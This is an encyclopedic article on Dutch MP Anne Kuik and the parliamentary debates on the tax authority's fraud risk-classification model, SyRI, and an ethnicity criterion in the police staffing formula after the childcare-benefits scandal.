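# Anne Kuik and the Dutch parliamentary debates on risk-profiling algorithms after the childcare-benefits scandal

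## The childcare-benefits scandal and Anne Kuik's place in parliament

Anne Kuik is a Dutch jurist who sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the directly elected chamber of parliament, for the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA) from 23 March 2017 to 5 December 2023. Her term covered the main debates on the algorithms that the tax authority used to select parents for fraud checks, but the parliamentary records consulted contain no statement by her about them.

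Those debates grew out of the childcare-benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefit. One of its tools was the risk classification model, an algorithm that scored benefit applications so that staff could check those with the highest scores. But much of the financial damage came from the repayment rules, which applied regardless of how a parent had come to the authority's attention.

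### Advances, settlement and the all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of daycare and childminding, mainly for parents who work, and its share falls as their income rises. The tax authority (Belastingdienst) paid this childcare benefit in monthly advances based on parents' own estimates of their income and hours of care. After the year ended, it calculated the final entitlement from the actual figures and settled the difference. Parents who had committed no fraud routinely had to repay part of the advance because they had earned more than expected.

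The trouble began with parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost of childcare, including their own share. Until October 2019 the tax authority, backed by the highest administrative court, read the law to mean that these parents were entitled to no benefit at all for the year in question. In an invented example, a year's care costs €12,000, and a parent receives €10,000 in advances but can prove only €1,500 of the €2,000 she should pay herself. If the benefit shrank in proportion to the proven costs, she would keep 11,500/12,000 of it and repay about €420. Under the all-or-nothing reading she owed the whole €10,000, or €30,000 if the authority went back over three such years.

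In *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*, a written statement to a parliamentary committee, Uijlenbroek (2020) said that many parents got into difficulty between 2010 and 2015 and that reclaims sometimes ran to tens of thousands of euros. Uijlenbroek, who had headed the tax authority from January 2017 to January 2020, acknowledged that this had pushed families into poverty and strained relationships. In a debate record on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, a speaker recalled people whom officials took for fraudsters over a forgotten signature or a wrong date of birth, and some who had to repay twice their annual salary. The speaker added that the tax authority had itself lost documents while holding parents to an impossible burden of proof. A politician chose these examples, and they don't show what the average case was like, but they are consistent with an all-or-nothing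 rule, under which the size of the claim depends on the benefit received and hardly at all on the size of the error.

A later parliamentary inquiry examined why the state had built such a system. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and the Law") states that the distinction between deliberate misuse (fraud) and mistakes had disappeared. Lawmakers had made parents and benefit claimants responsible for the accuracy of the data in schemes where mistakes were easy to make, and had then attached large repayments and heavier fines to those mistakes. After years of budget cuts, agencies also worked with "business cases" in which the expected proceeds from wrongly paid benefits justified the cost of looking for them, which gave the agencies a financial reason to keep searching for fraud even where there was none.

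In its findings on data, the committee concluded that structural failings in risk-based supervision had brought certain groups under suspicion of fraud more often, violating their rights to privacy and equal treatment. Its case studies include the risk classification model and System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked government databases to flag possible welfare and tax fraud.

### From one childminding agency to the fall of a cabinet

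In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families who had all used the same childminding agency. The authority had stopped their childcare benefit in 2014 on suspicion of fraud at the agency, without establishing that the individual parents had done anything wrong. From 2018 journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws showed that many more families were affected, and Pieter Omtzigt of the CDA and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party, both members of the House, kept pressing ministers for documents.

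In October 2019 the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest administrative court in benefit cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading it had upheld for years. A government-appointed advisory committee reported the next month that the tax authority had treated parents who used the agency with "institutional bias". Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December.

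The House then set up its own interrogation committee under the CDA member Chris van Dam. The committee questioned officials and ministers under oath in November 2020 and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") on 17 December. *Ongekend onrecht* concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in running the childcare benefit. It criticised the tax authority, ministers, the administrative courts and parliament itself, as lawmaker.

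On 15 January 2021, two months before a general election, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the report *Ongekend onrecht* and stayed on as a caretaker government. The report dealt with the whole administration of the benefit, from the law to the courts. Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, therefore gave too narrow an account when it connected the cabinet's fall to discrimination and other abuses in the use of the tax authority's algorithm. Kuik's party, the CDA, belonged to the governing coalition throughout, and its minister Wopke Hoekstra headed the finance ministry, which includes the tax authority. CDA members were among the government's sharpest critics on the subject, even though their party shared responsibility for it.

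*Ongekend onrecht* had set out what happened, and the House ordered the wider inquiry to find out why. The inquiry committee's 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht*, also criticised the House. According to the report, a majority in parliament had approved poor laws and then failed to repair them, and members had helped to make fraud policy harsher. The committee warned that the underlying patterns persisted and that a new scandal could happen "tomorrow".

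The number of victims has been difficult to establish. More than 69,000 parents applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, but an applicant becomes a recognised victim only if the finance ministry's recovery organisation reviews the file and finds that the authority treated them unjustly. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400 at the end of 2025. According to the state secretary's letter with the government's 23rd progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), available on the monitoring site 1848.nl, nearly all of these reviews are complete. The work had by then moved on to compensation for additional damage.

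The number of recognised victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, relying on seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) summarises *NRC*'s findings that senior officials and responsible politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and that help for the real victims had been delayed as a result. The ministry is not asking for the money back. In a letter to the House of 3 July, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), the state secretary accepted that the reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions. The number of people the state has recognised and compensated may therefore be much larger than the number it wronged.

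### How the House divides its work

The House has 150 members, who cannot each follow every subject, so each party group divides the subjects among its members. The party's spokesperson for a subject does nearly all of its speaking on it. The Tweede Kamer's *Woordvoerders cie. OCW* (2017), a list of education spokespersons from November 2017, shows how finely a party can divide subjects. The CDA, which then had 19 seats, had one member for schools, another for higher education and Kuik for vocational education. The liberal party D66 assigned all three to a single member.

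Parliament does much of its detailed work in committee debates, where the spokespersons on a subject question a minister or state secretary for a few hours. Few members attend. The record of a 2021 debate on human trafficking and prostitution lists seven members present, including Kuik (Tweede Kamer, 2021). A member who wants the House to take a position afterwards can ask for a short plenary debate with two minutes per speaker. The Tweede Kamer's *Sprekerslijst* (2021) for one such debate on the same subject, held on 22 June 2021, lists seven speakers from seven parties, including Kuik for the CDA.

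These short debates exist largely so that members can submit motions. A motion is a brief text with a fixed form, in which the House, "having heard the deliberations", notes certain facts and then asks the government to do something. For example, in *Motie van het lid Kuik c.s.*, from June 2018, Kuik (2018) noted the violence and exploitation facing women refugees and asked the government for an integrated approach to preventing sexual exploitation. A motion needs a majority to pass, but it does not become law. Ministers can decline to carry it out, though doing so causes them some political damage.

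One or more members of parliament can send a minister a numbered list of written questions without a majority or a debate, and the minister has to reply in writing. In May 2020, Kuik, Rog and Van Toorenburg (2020) questioned the state secretary for justice about the criminal exploitation of Dutch school pupils (*Vragen van de leden Kuik, Rog en Van Toorenburg*). Members still ask such questions about the benefits scandal. On 3 December 2026, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the state secretary for finance about a week-old ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of a parent caught up in the affair (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). Inge van Dijk sits for the CDA.

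Because of this division of labour, the parliamentary record contains little about what an individual member thinks about subjects outside her portfolio. Her views can seldom be learned from votes either, because the House normally votes by show of hands and the record gives the result by party group. But the division of labour is a custom, and any member may put a written question on any subject or add her name to a colleague's motion.

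### Kuik's portfolios and other duties

Kuik took a law degree at the University of Groningen, where she studied civil, constitutional and administrative law, and she sat on the city's municipal council from 2010 to 2017. In her first term in the House, she spoke for the CDA on development cooperation, secondary vocational education, prevention policy (public health measures against harms such as smoking and drinking), prostitution policy and human trafficking. Her parliamentary papers match these subjects. They include the education list, the documents on trafficking, and two motions on alcohol that appear in a Tweede Kamer voting list from the 2020–2021 session, one about funding for education on young people's drinking and one about age checks for remote sales.

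After the March 2021 election, in which Kuik stood third on the party's list, security and terrorism replaced vocational education in her portfolio. The portfolio list of the CDA (2023), in force from 10 May of that year, gives her justice and security and prevention policy, while development cooperation had gone to a colleague. The same list assigns the subjects closest to the benefits algorithms to two other people, with benefits going to Inge van Dijk and both digital affairs and racism and discrimination to Evert Jan Slootweg. Kuik's field was still connected to these subjects, since the justice ministry is also responsible for general data-protection law, but a debate about the tax authority's risk model would ordinarily have fallen to Van Dijk or Slootweg.

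At the end of 2020 Kuik also joined the temporary committee that prepared a parliamentary inquiry into gas extraction in Groningen, where decades of drilling had caused earthquakes and damaged thousands of homes. She then served on the inquiry committee itself, which reported in February 2023. From April 2021 she belonged to the Presidium, the Speaker and deputy speakers who run the House. Deputy speakers take turns chairing debates, and a Tweede Kamer record from the 2021–2022 session shows Kuik chairing a plenary sitting. Her name at the head of a transcript can therefore mean that she chaired the debate and did not argue in it.

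She also took temporary leave in 2022, which began on 3 May, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Mededelingen* (2022), and lasted until 22 August. Slootweg took the oath as her replacement on 10 May, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Beëdiging van de heer E.J. Slootweg (CDA)*. He sat in the House that summer as a member in his own right. He was back by May 2023, when the party listed him for digital affairs, and he also served on the inquiry committee on fraud policy until the election that November.

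Kuik once spoke for her party on a theme that the scandal had made urgent. According to the Tweede Kamer record, she said in a debate on the profile for a new Speaker on 31 March 2021 that power needs good counter-power, a cause she associated with her colleague Omtzigt, and that careless lawmaking hurts people. She and members of ten other parties had signed a motion asking that the next Speaker promote the House's independence from the government and see that bills are handled carefully. The benefits affair was an obvious background to such remarks at the time, but she spoke about how parliament should work and did not mention childcare benefit or algorithms.

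Kuik lost her seat in the election of November 2023, when the CDA fell from 15 seats to five. The Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van de Kamer in oude samenstelling* (2023) records that, at the farewell sitting on 5 December, the Speaker praised her work for victims of the drug trade, human trafficking and forced prostitution, and thanked her for her part in the Groningen inquiry and the Presidium. The Speaker did not mention the benefits scandal in Kuik's tribute, but it came up in tributes to other departing members, including Farid Azarkan of DENK, who was credited with standing up for its victims alongside colleagues. A tribute of a few sentences leaves out most of a member's work, so the omission proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the portfolio lists.

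## How the state selected people for fraud checks, up to 2020

By 2010, three years before it had an algorithm for this, the tax authority was selecting benefit applicants for extra checks with a simple rule. Anyone due more than €20,000 a year was classed as "high benefit, high risk". The rule came from VAT supervision and suited childcare benefit badly. Because the benefit rises as income falls, a search for large benefits turned up mostly poor parents, as the inquiry committee noted in the Tweede Kamer's 2024 report. A memo from July 2010 included an example of how staff might rank these cases, with 5 points for a single parent, 10 for an applicant with a foreign nationality, 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican, and a deduction of 50 points for anyone with assets.

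### The risk classification model

The tax authority wanted to catch incorrect applications before it paid the advances, partly to spare parents large repayments later. In April 2013 its managers approved a proposal by the consultancy Deloitte to pilot a model that would learn to recognise such applications. Five days later a television programme reported on benefit fraud by a criminal group that had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names. Amid the outcry, officials decided to speed up the work, and staff developed, tested and launched the model between 27 and 30 April, the weekend of the king's inauguration. They wrote no functional design and did not assess the privacy risks. Experienced colleagues suggested the indicators, and nobody tested beforehand whether these predicted errors. The model remained in use until 2019.

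*Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the clearest description of how the model worked. The model used data from the system in which the tax authority calculated and paid benefits. It assessed each application on a few dozen indicators, including the distance between home and daycare and, until October 2018, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The inquiry committee also lists income, single parenthood and the age of the applicant's citizen service number, the personal number people use in dealings with the government. A number issued long after its holder's birth suggests that the holder immigrated.

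Staff supplied examples of correct and incorrect applications to train the model. The training produced a scorecard, a table that assigned points to each indicator. Each month the tax authority ran applications and changes through the scorecard, which gave each a risk score between 0 and 1. A high score meant that an application resembled earlier incorrect ones on several indicators.

Staff manually checked the files with the highest scores. An employee told the regulator that this meant the top 100. According to the tax authority, staff in principle checked every file scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring files below that. The person handling a file knew only that the system had flagged it as suspicious, not which indicators had produced the score, but could see the applicant's nationality in the payment system.

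The tax authority could delay its decision on a selected parent's benefit, and with it the new amount, and it usually asked for documents in the meantime. If the employee was satisfied, the parent received the benefit with any arrears. A parent who could not prove her costs was subject to the all-or-nothing rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two mothers apply on the same day. Both were born in Rotterdam, earn the same, use the same daycare and raise a child alone. One is a Dutch citizen and the other a Polish citizen registered with the municipality, and both are entitled to the benefit. Their other indicators give each a score of 0.74. The model adds nothing for Dutch citizenship and 0.08 for Polish citizenship, which raises the Polish mother's score to 0.82. An employee opens the Polish mother's file, holds back her payment and asks for receipts, while the Dutch mother gets her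 money on time. If both have lost the same receipt, only the Polish mother has to account for it at this stage. Had their other indicators come to 0.30, citizenship would have made no practical difference. As the director of the benefits department told the regulator, foreign nationality was not enough by itself for a high score.

The model's real weights are hard to recover. The finance ministry gave the inquiry committee scorecard files and two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, but the model itself and the results of its runs were missing, and the committee could not reconstruct how it had worked. In December 2019, the tax authority gave an advisory committee figures on the people chosen through the "high benefit, high risk" selection. The inquiry committee found that this selection had the same flaws as the model and reinforced it.

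| Characteristic | Highest-risk group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Not a Dutch citizen | 21.2% | 4.5% |

Non-citizens were almost five times as common in the highest-risk group as outside it, yet nearly four in five parents in that group were Dutch. Low income and single parenthood distinguished the group more than citizenship did. In 2021 the government told the House that it could not rule out bias in the model, but that demography partly explained the pattern, because people on low incomes receive the highest benefits.

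The selection also reinforced itself, because staff could find errors only in the files they opened, and their findings could become training examples for the model. The tax authority did not correct for this statistically. The committee concluded that, as a result, single mothers and people with low incomes or a non-Dutch background were repeatedly selected for checks. Deloitte observed in 2016 that the tax authority was not retraining the model regularly and that its staff did not properly understand the scores, even as they used them for more and more purposes.

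One of those purposes was fraud investigation, although the designers had meant the model to find errors, most of which are innocent. The regulator reported in July 2020 that CAF, a team set up to tackle organised fraud, had used the scores to add information to tips it received. In December 2021 the government nevertheless told the House that CAF investigations into benefits had not used the model, a statement it corrected in April 2022.

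### Three uses of nationality

The regulator found three practices unlawful, for different reasons: the use of a citizenship indicator in the model, the tax authority's storage of data on second nationalities, and searches by its staff for people of a particular nationality. Accounts of the affair often do not distinguish between them.

The model recorded only whether a person was Dutch. It counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch and treated all foreign nationalities alike. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it had used it since 2013. Nationality is relevant to eligibility because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully, but it is a crude substitute for lawful residence, as the case of the Polish mother shows. The regulator held that the indicator was unnecessary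 and therefore unlawful, because one that combined nationality with municipal registration or a residence permit would have been more accurate and less intrusive.

It also found the indicator discriminatory because non-citizens were more likely to be checked than citizens in comparable circumstances, and the tax authority had no objective justification for the difference. The European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons" for treating people differently because of their nationality. The tax authority had already removed the indicator by the time of these findings, but its stated reason was that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors.

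Second nationality played no part in the model. The tax authority held it because, until January 2014, the municipal population register recorded the other nationalities of Dutch citizens, and the benefits system copied them. A new register left them out, but the benefits system kept the old entries. In January 2020 it still contained a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. Since Dutch citizenship satisfies the nationality condition, a second nationality cannot affect the decision, and the tax authority had no legal ground for keeping it. The regulator did not call the storage itself discriminatory.

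The searches came closest to what most people would call ethnic profiling. When a tip came in about possible organised fraud, staff looked up the nationalities of the applicants involved, including second nationalities, because they reasoned that people from the same background might be acting together. In January 2014, a tip about false tax deductions involved 120 to 150 people and an internet connection at a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Staff responded by retrieving a list of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit. The list contained 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The staff's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

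A month later two citizen service numbers from an old fraud case became active again, and staff retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the preceding seven months. The tax authority considered 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters. It stopped requesting nationality in such searches in June 2019 and admitted that it had gone too far. The regulator found the searches unnecessary and discriminatory, and saw no evidence that nationality had ever helped a fraud investigation.

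The regulator found insufficient proof of racial discrimination, partly because it saw no other data in the model that would tie nationality to ethnic origin. That is hard to reconcile with the model's use of the age of a person's citizen service number, which the inquiry committee later described as a proxy for a migration background. Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that using nationality in the model amounted to racial profiling, and in 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority.

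On 25 November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) fined Wopke Hoekstra €2.75 million as the minister legally responsible for the data. The fine covered the stored second nationalities, the indicator and the searches, but only from 2016 onwards, so it excluded the 2014 searches for Ghanaian and Bulgarian nationals.

The regulator's report led to written questions from party groups in the House. D66 asked about other possible misuse of nationality data. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer, the government referred to several uses elsewhere in the tax authority that it had disclosed in October 2020. The CDA group asked about a tip the regulator had received in July 2017, which alleged that clients of foreign origin at one childcare provider had lost their benefit while Dutch clients kept theirs. The government answered that it had investigated and found no such distinction, and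 that the tax authority had stopped the benefits of parents from both groups. It added that the model did not use second nationality.

This answer agrees with the regulator's findings about second nationality. It can also be reconciled with the finding that the model discriminated, because that finding concerned the chance of a check across the whole country and could be true even if nobody at this one provider stopped benefits by origin. But the answer is weak evidence of equal treatment because it gave no numbers. Its statement that both groups were affected would be true even if the tax authority had stopped benefits for nine in ten foreign parents and one in ten Dutch parents. The tax authority's earlier assurances had also proved unreliable. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people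 for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department conceded that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete.

### SyRI

SyRI was separate from the tax authority's model and did not cause the benefits scandal. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the minister of social affairs for permission to use it in a joint project, usually in a particular neighbourhood. Both chambers of parliament passed its legal basis without a debate. A decree then listed 17 categories of data that participants could link, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. An earlier version had the word "anonymous" in its name. The government dropped the word after advice from the Council of State, because the system replaced names with codes that could be traced back to people.

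SyRI looked for combinations of records that seemed improbable. If someone claimed rent benefit for a house she owned, one of the two records was probably wrong, and the 2018 version of the neighbourhood model gave this up to 100 points. A single person on benefits could get 50 points for using very little water, since he might be living elsewhere, or 20 for using a lot, since somebody might be living with him. Paying dog tax for three or more dogs was worth 20 points. A person who had spent five years on social assistance without claiming the available supplements could get 100 points on suspicion of a hidden income, although officials acknowledged in their notes that he might just be very poor.

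Analysts at the labour inspectorate reviewed everyone who scored above a cut-off and removed the obvious false alarms. The rest became risk reports, which marked a person as worth investigating for possible fraud or another breach of the rules. The project team then compared each report with current information before deciding on a check. These safeguards went further than anything in the tax authority's model, but outsiders could not judge whether they worked, because the government kept the indicators secret while SyRI was in use. It published documents about the models only in 2023, after a freedom-of-information request. According to the documents, officials had removed 36 indicators in 2018, some because they were weak or unreliable.

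A coalition of civil-society groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state in 2018. On 5 February 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and declared the legislation non-binding. Article 8 allows a government to interfere with private life for certain purposes if it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion. The court accepted fighting fraud as such a purpose but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, chiefly because it made the use of SyRI insufficiently transparent and verifiable. The court also saw a real risk of indirect discrimination. Because the state could link large amounts of data, used risk profiles and deployed the system in so-called problem neighbourhoods, SyRI might unintentionally draw connections based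 on low social status or an immigrant background.

In that ruling, the court identified a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It rejected the legislation "in its current form", so it might have accepted a more transparent law, and it did not prohibit risk profiling in general. The case did not concern the tax authority's model.

SyRI is best treated separately from the benefits scandal. The state used it in five projects between 2015 and 2019, after the tax authority had stopped the benefits of the families at the childminding agency. According to the Tweede Kamer's inquiry report, none of the five produced a case worth investigating. The state had used an earlier version 17 times. The one link between SyRI and the tax authority's system was an agreement, recorded in a ministry memo from January 2018, to add two indicators to SyRI that drew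 on the tax authority's risk scores for rent and childcare benefit.

### What the algorithm did and what people did

The first large reclaims with serious consequences for parents date from 2008 to 2010, before the risk classification model existed. In 2009 staff kept a spreadsheet of the citizen service numbers of people whose benefits they had blocked, some on suspicion alone and others because a document had not yet arrived. The list was out of date or incomplete, but a parent whose number was still blocked received nothing.

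The law, and the way officials and judges interpreted it, determined the size of the reclaims. The Council of State had urged the government to include a general hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in harsh cases, but Parliament passed the benefits law without one. Parents who the tax authority decided had acted with intent or gross negligence could not get a repayment plan suited to their income, and many of them had to repay more each month than they earned.

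Managers had promised that fraud checks would bring in €25 million a year. When they saw that they would miss this target, they ordered intensive checks on 2,000 more recipients. They took the staff for these checks from the department that handled objections, so parents who contested a decision waited longer.

The model determined whose file an employee opened, so it led to unequal scrutiny and to payments being held up during checks. Officials spread the suspicion further by sharing its scores. A parent with complete records might suffer nothing worse, but even a delay was harmful if she needed the money to pay for daycare. For a parent with a gap in her records, a high score could lead to a ruinous demand for repayment. In December 2021 Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for finance, told the House that applicants whose applications the model ranked as most likely to contain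 errors had also run a greater risk of a large correction, because the tax authority applied the rules too strictly.

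## Who spoke in the debates, 2019 to 2023, and what is on record from Kuik

On 7 March 2023, Anne Kuik told the justice minister that ethnicity should not be a criterion in the formula that divides police officers among the Dutch regions. She did not mention childcare benefit or algorithms. In the records consulted, this is the closest she came to addressing the questions about the tax authority's risk classification model.

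Other CDA members spoke on those questions directly. Pieter Omtzigt dealt with fraud detection and second nationality, Inge van Dijk with benefits, and Harry van der Molen and later Evert Jan Slootweg with algorithms. In 2023, Kuik spoke on matters in her justice portfolio. Anyone searching the transcripts could confuse her with Attje Kuiken of the Labour Party, whose name comes directly after hers in a Tweede Kamer attendance list.

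| Date | Subject | CDA speaker or vote | How algorithms or origin came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2020 | Motion on police algorithms | Group voted against | The motion opposed ethnicity as a risk factor |
| 7 March 2023 | Police staffing, question hour | Kuik | Kuik objected to ethnicity as a criterion |
| 30 March 2023 | Cybercrime | Kuik | Others discussed social media algorithms |
| 19 April 2023 | Police | Kuik | Others attacked the ethnicity criterion |
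| 6 July 2023 | Police, short plenary debate | Kuik | A motion asked for "objective criteria" |

The CDA helped defeat a 2020 motion opposing algorithms that use ethnicity as a risk factor, even though Omtzigt had helped expose the scandal. The motion came to a vote in the month of the interrogation committee's hearings. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Politie* (2020), the CDA voted against it, while its coalition partners D66 and ChristenUnie voted for it with most of the left. The record does not include the parties' reasons. A party might have disliked the wording, or thought existing law sufficient, without wanting ethnicity in a risk score. The group vote also does not show Kuik's own opinion.

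### Ethnicity in the police staffing formula

The justice minister sets each regional police unit's staffing budget, in principle using a formula from 2010. In early 2023 the public broadcaster NOS reported that units in the east and north had far fewer officers than the formula entitled them to. Kuik raised this at question hour, when members question a minister in person. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* records that most of her questions to the minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, concerned the shortfall. She called it unfair and also dangerous, because criminals could settle where supervision was weakest.

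Kuik then asked which standards the formula contained. "We see criteria based on ethnicity," she said, adding that "we" should not want this and should look at social cohesion in neighbourhoods. The minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, promised a letter listing all the criteria. Kuik pointed out that the minister had still not responded on ethnicity and asked again. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius then confirmed that a "non-Western migration background" was one of the criteria. She said she hoped people had learned something in twelve years, and that socio-economic background might well be more useful.

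The minister attributed this alternative to Kuik, but she had proposed social cohesion, which is different. Neighbours in a poor district may know and help one another more than those in a prosperous one. Kuik did not say how the police should measure cohesion, or whether she objected to ethnicity because it was unjust or because it was a poor guide to police work. She clearly objected to one criterion in one formula, but that is little evidence of what she thought about how the tax authority selected parents.

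After Kuik's questions, other members made the link to the benefits scandal. Hanneke van der Werf of D66 recalled that the House had responded to the scandal by asking the government to screen its systems for discriminatory factors. The results covered the police but did not mention the staffing formula. Sylvana Simons of BIJ1, a small anti-racist party, referred to two letters from July and October 2022 that were supposed to give the answer for the whole justice ministry on indicators related to origin. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius replied that she had informed the House properly. She said the formula was not a risk profile, because it did not profile individuals.

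That is a real difference, because the tax authority's model selected a particular parent's file for an employee to review, whereas the formula divided money among large regional units, and local authorities decided where in each region the officers went. But profiling by area can also burden individuals, since people who live where the state concentrates its checks are more likely to be checked, whatever they have done. The court in the SyRI case had seen a similar danger in the use of that system in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The comparison is complicated because extra police, unlike extra fraud checks, are also a service that people want. Kuik and several others in question hour wanted more officers for their regions.

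### Kuik's other contributions in 2023

On 30 March the committees for justice and for digital affairs held a joint debate on cybercrime. The agenda covered crime and hatred online, but not the state's own algorithms. One of the three members of the government present was Alexandra van Huffelen, by then state secretary for digitalisation, who had answered for the tax authority's model in 2021.

The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) shows Kuik speaking mainly about children and young people. She warned that adults who want to exploit children can reach them more easily than ever, and asked whether a lesson programme for the last years of primary school covered risks such as sexting. She wanted wider use of Hack_Right, which tries to put young hackers back on the right path, and suggested that the government could use their talents. She also asked why the Netherlands had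 not joined an American initiative against commercial spyware, and who was behind the online hatred of women.

In this debate, Kuik spoke about fraud against citizens. Citing research by the University of Twente, she said that 70% of fraud took place online and only 11.8% of victims had come forward. She worried that the authorities saw too little of the fraud. Algorithms came up only in connection with social media. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 said that they amplify extreme opinions, and Van Huffelen said that users of the large platforms must be able to switch them off. The subject closest to the benefits affair was data sharing. Queeny Rajkowski of the liberal VVD wanted banks, police and prosecutors to share more information about online criminals. Kuik did not take up this proposal in her speeches.

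Three weeks later, on 19 April, Kuik spoke for the first time as the CDA's police spokesperson. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) for that day lists agenda items that included a report that the personal data of benefits-scandal victims had been consulted unusually often, and rules for police use of facial recognition. Kuik's opening speech did not cover either item or return to the ethnicity criterion. She again asked for more officers in rural and border provinces, saying that Limburg had 351 kilometres of foreign border and received 44% of international requests for legal assistance but had the smallest team.

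In the same speech she passed on a complaint from border municipalities that the Belgian authorities had much wider powers to use automatic number-plate recognition against crime, and asked whether the two countries could run joint pilots. This was her only point about automated data in the speech, and she wanted the police to be able to do more with it.

Van der Werf asked whether the House itself should say what a new staffing formula must take into account. Kuik agreed, but thought mayors and people in the field would know better than politicians. The two members submitted a motion on the subject in July. In her short speech, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Politie*, Kuik explained her support by citing the needs of rural areas and regions with cross-border crime. Her written questions of 17 October, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kuik (CDA)* (2023), were about threatened cuts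 to the police budget.

### What DENK and the Socialist Party wanted

Stephan van Baarle of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, went much further than Kuik on the staffing formula. In March he asked the minister to disable the criterion at once. In April he asked her to condemn its past use, to find out whether other police plans contained similar indicators, and to guarantee that the new formula would never refer to origin, directly or indirectly. He wanted the same guarantee for the algorithms behind facial recognition.

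Yeşilgöz-Zegerius replied that independent researchers had derived the formula's criteria from the workload reported by mayors and police forces, and that the House had known about the criteria and approved them. Although an independent review had yet to begin, she said that such an indicator had no place in a new formula, but she would not pass judgment on the original decision. Van der Werf found this hard to follow. She argued that if the minister was so certain the criterion should not return, she could surely also say that it had been wrong.

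The minister's account of how long the police had used the formula also changed. In March she said that it was being applied, including to the distribution of new officers, and that the police had worked with it for twelve years. In April she said that nobody had updated its data since its introduction and that the police had not actively used it since 2013. Van Baarle pointed to the minister's own letter, which stated that the distribution since 2013 had been based on more factors than the formula alone. That wording implies that the formula still had some influence, so it is unclear how many officers were placed differently after 2013 because of the ethnicity criterion.

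Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party, standing in as her party's police spokesperson, was more concerned with whether outsiders could check what the police did with data. She asked how the minister would carry out the House's request to include algorithms used in the justice system in the algorithm register, the public list in which government bodies describe their algorithms. She presented this as a lesson learned the hard way and said she was not casting suspicion on every algorithm. She also doubted the case for facial recognition because, as she read the rules, it did not save police capacity and intruded heavily on privacy.

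Both members pressed the minister on the personal data of the scandal's victims. Van Baarle asked whether the police had received a list of affected parents. The police had replied that they could not tell because they had not recorded it. Leijten said that such searches frightened people who had already been through the benefits affair. Misuse cannot be ruled out without those records, though their absence does not prove it, and the parents had good reason not to accept an assurance without evidence.

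### Whether neutral indicators can avoid discrimination

Nearly everyone in these debates wanted to replace ethnicity with something more neutral. Whether that would end the unequal treatment depends on how risk-profiling algorithms work.

The researchers behind the staffing formula started from the workload that the police and municipalities had reported. They then used regression, a statistical method, to find the combination of characteristics from national statistics that best reproduced that workload. One characteristic was the number of "non-Western allochtonen", an official term at the time for residents with a family background outside the West. According to Van Baarle, the criminal investigation part of the formula counted all of them, and the enforcement part counted those aged 15 to 30.

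Yeşilgöz-Zegerius argued that this was a correlation, not a claim about causes, and that these residents might appear in police work as victims or witnesses as well as suspects. Van Baarle replied that the documents referred to characteristics that "explained" the workload, so the researchers had meant a cause. The minister was right about the statistics, since a characteristic can statistically "explain" differences without causing them. But this does not answer the objection, since a formula can treat areas differently because of their residents' origin without any theory about why origin matters, and the tax authority's model did not need one either.

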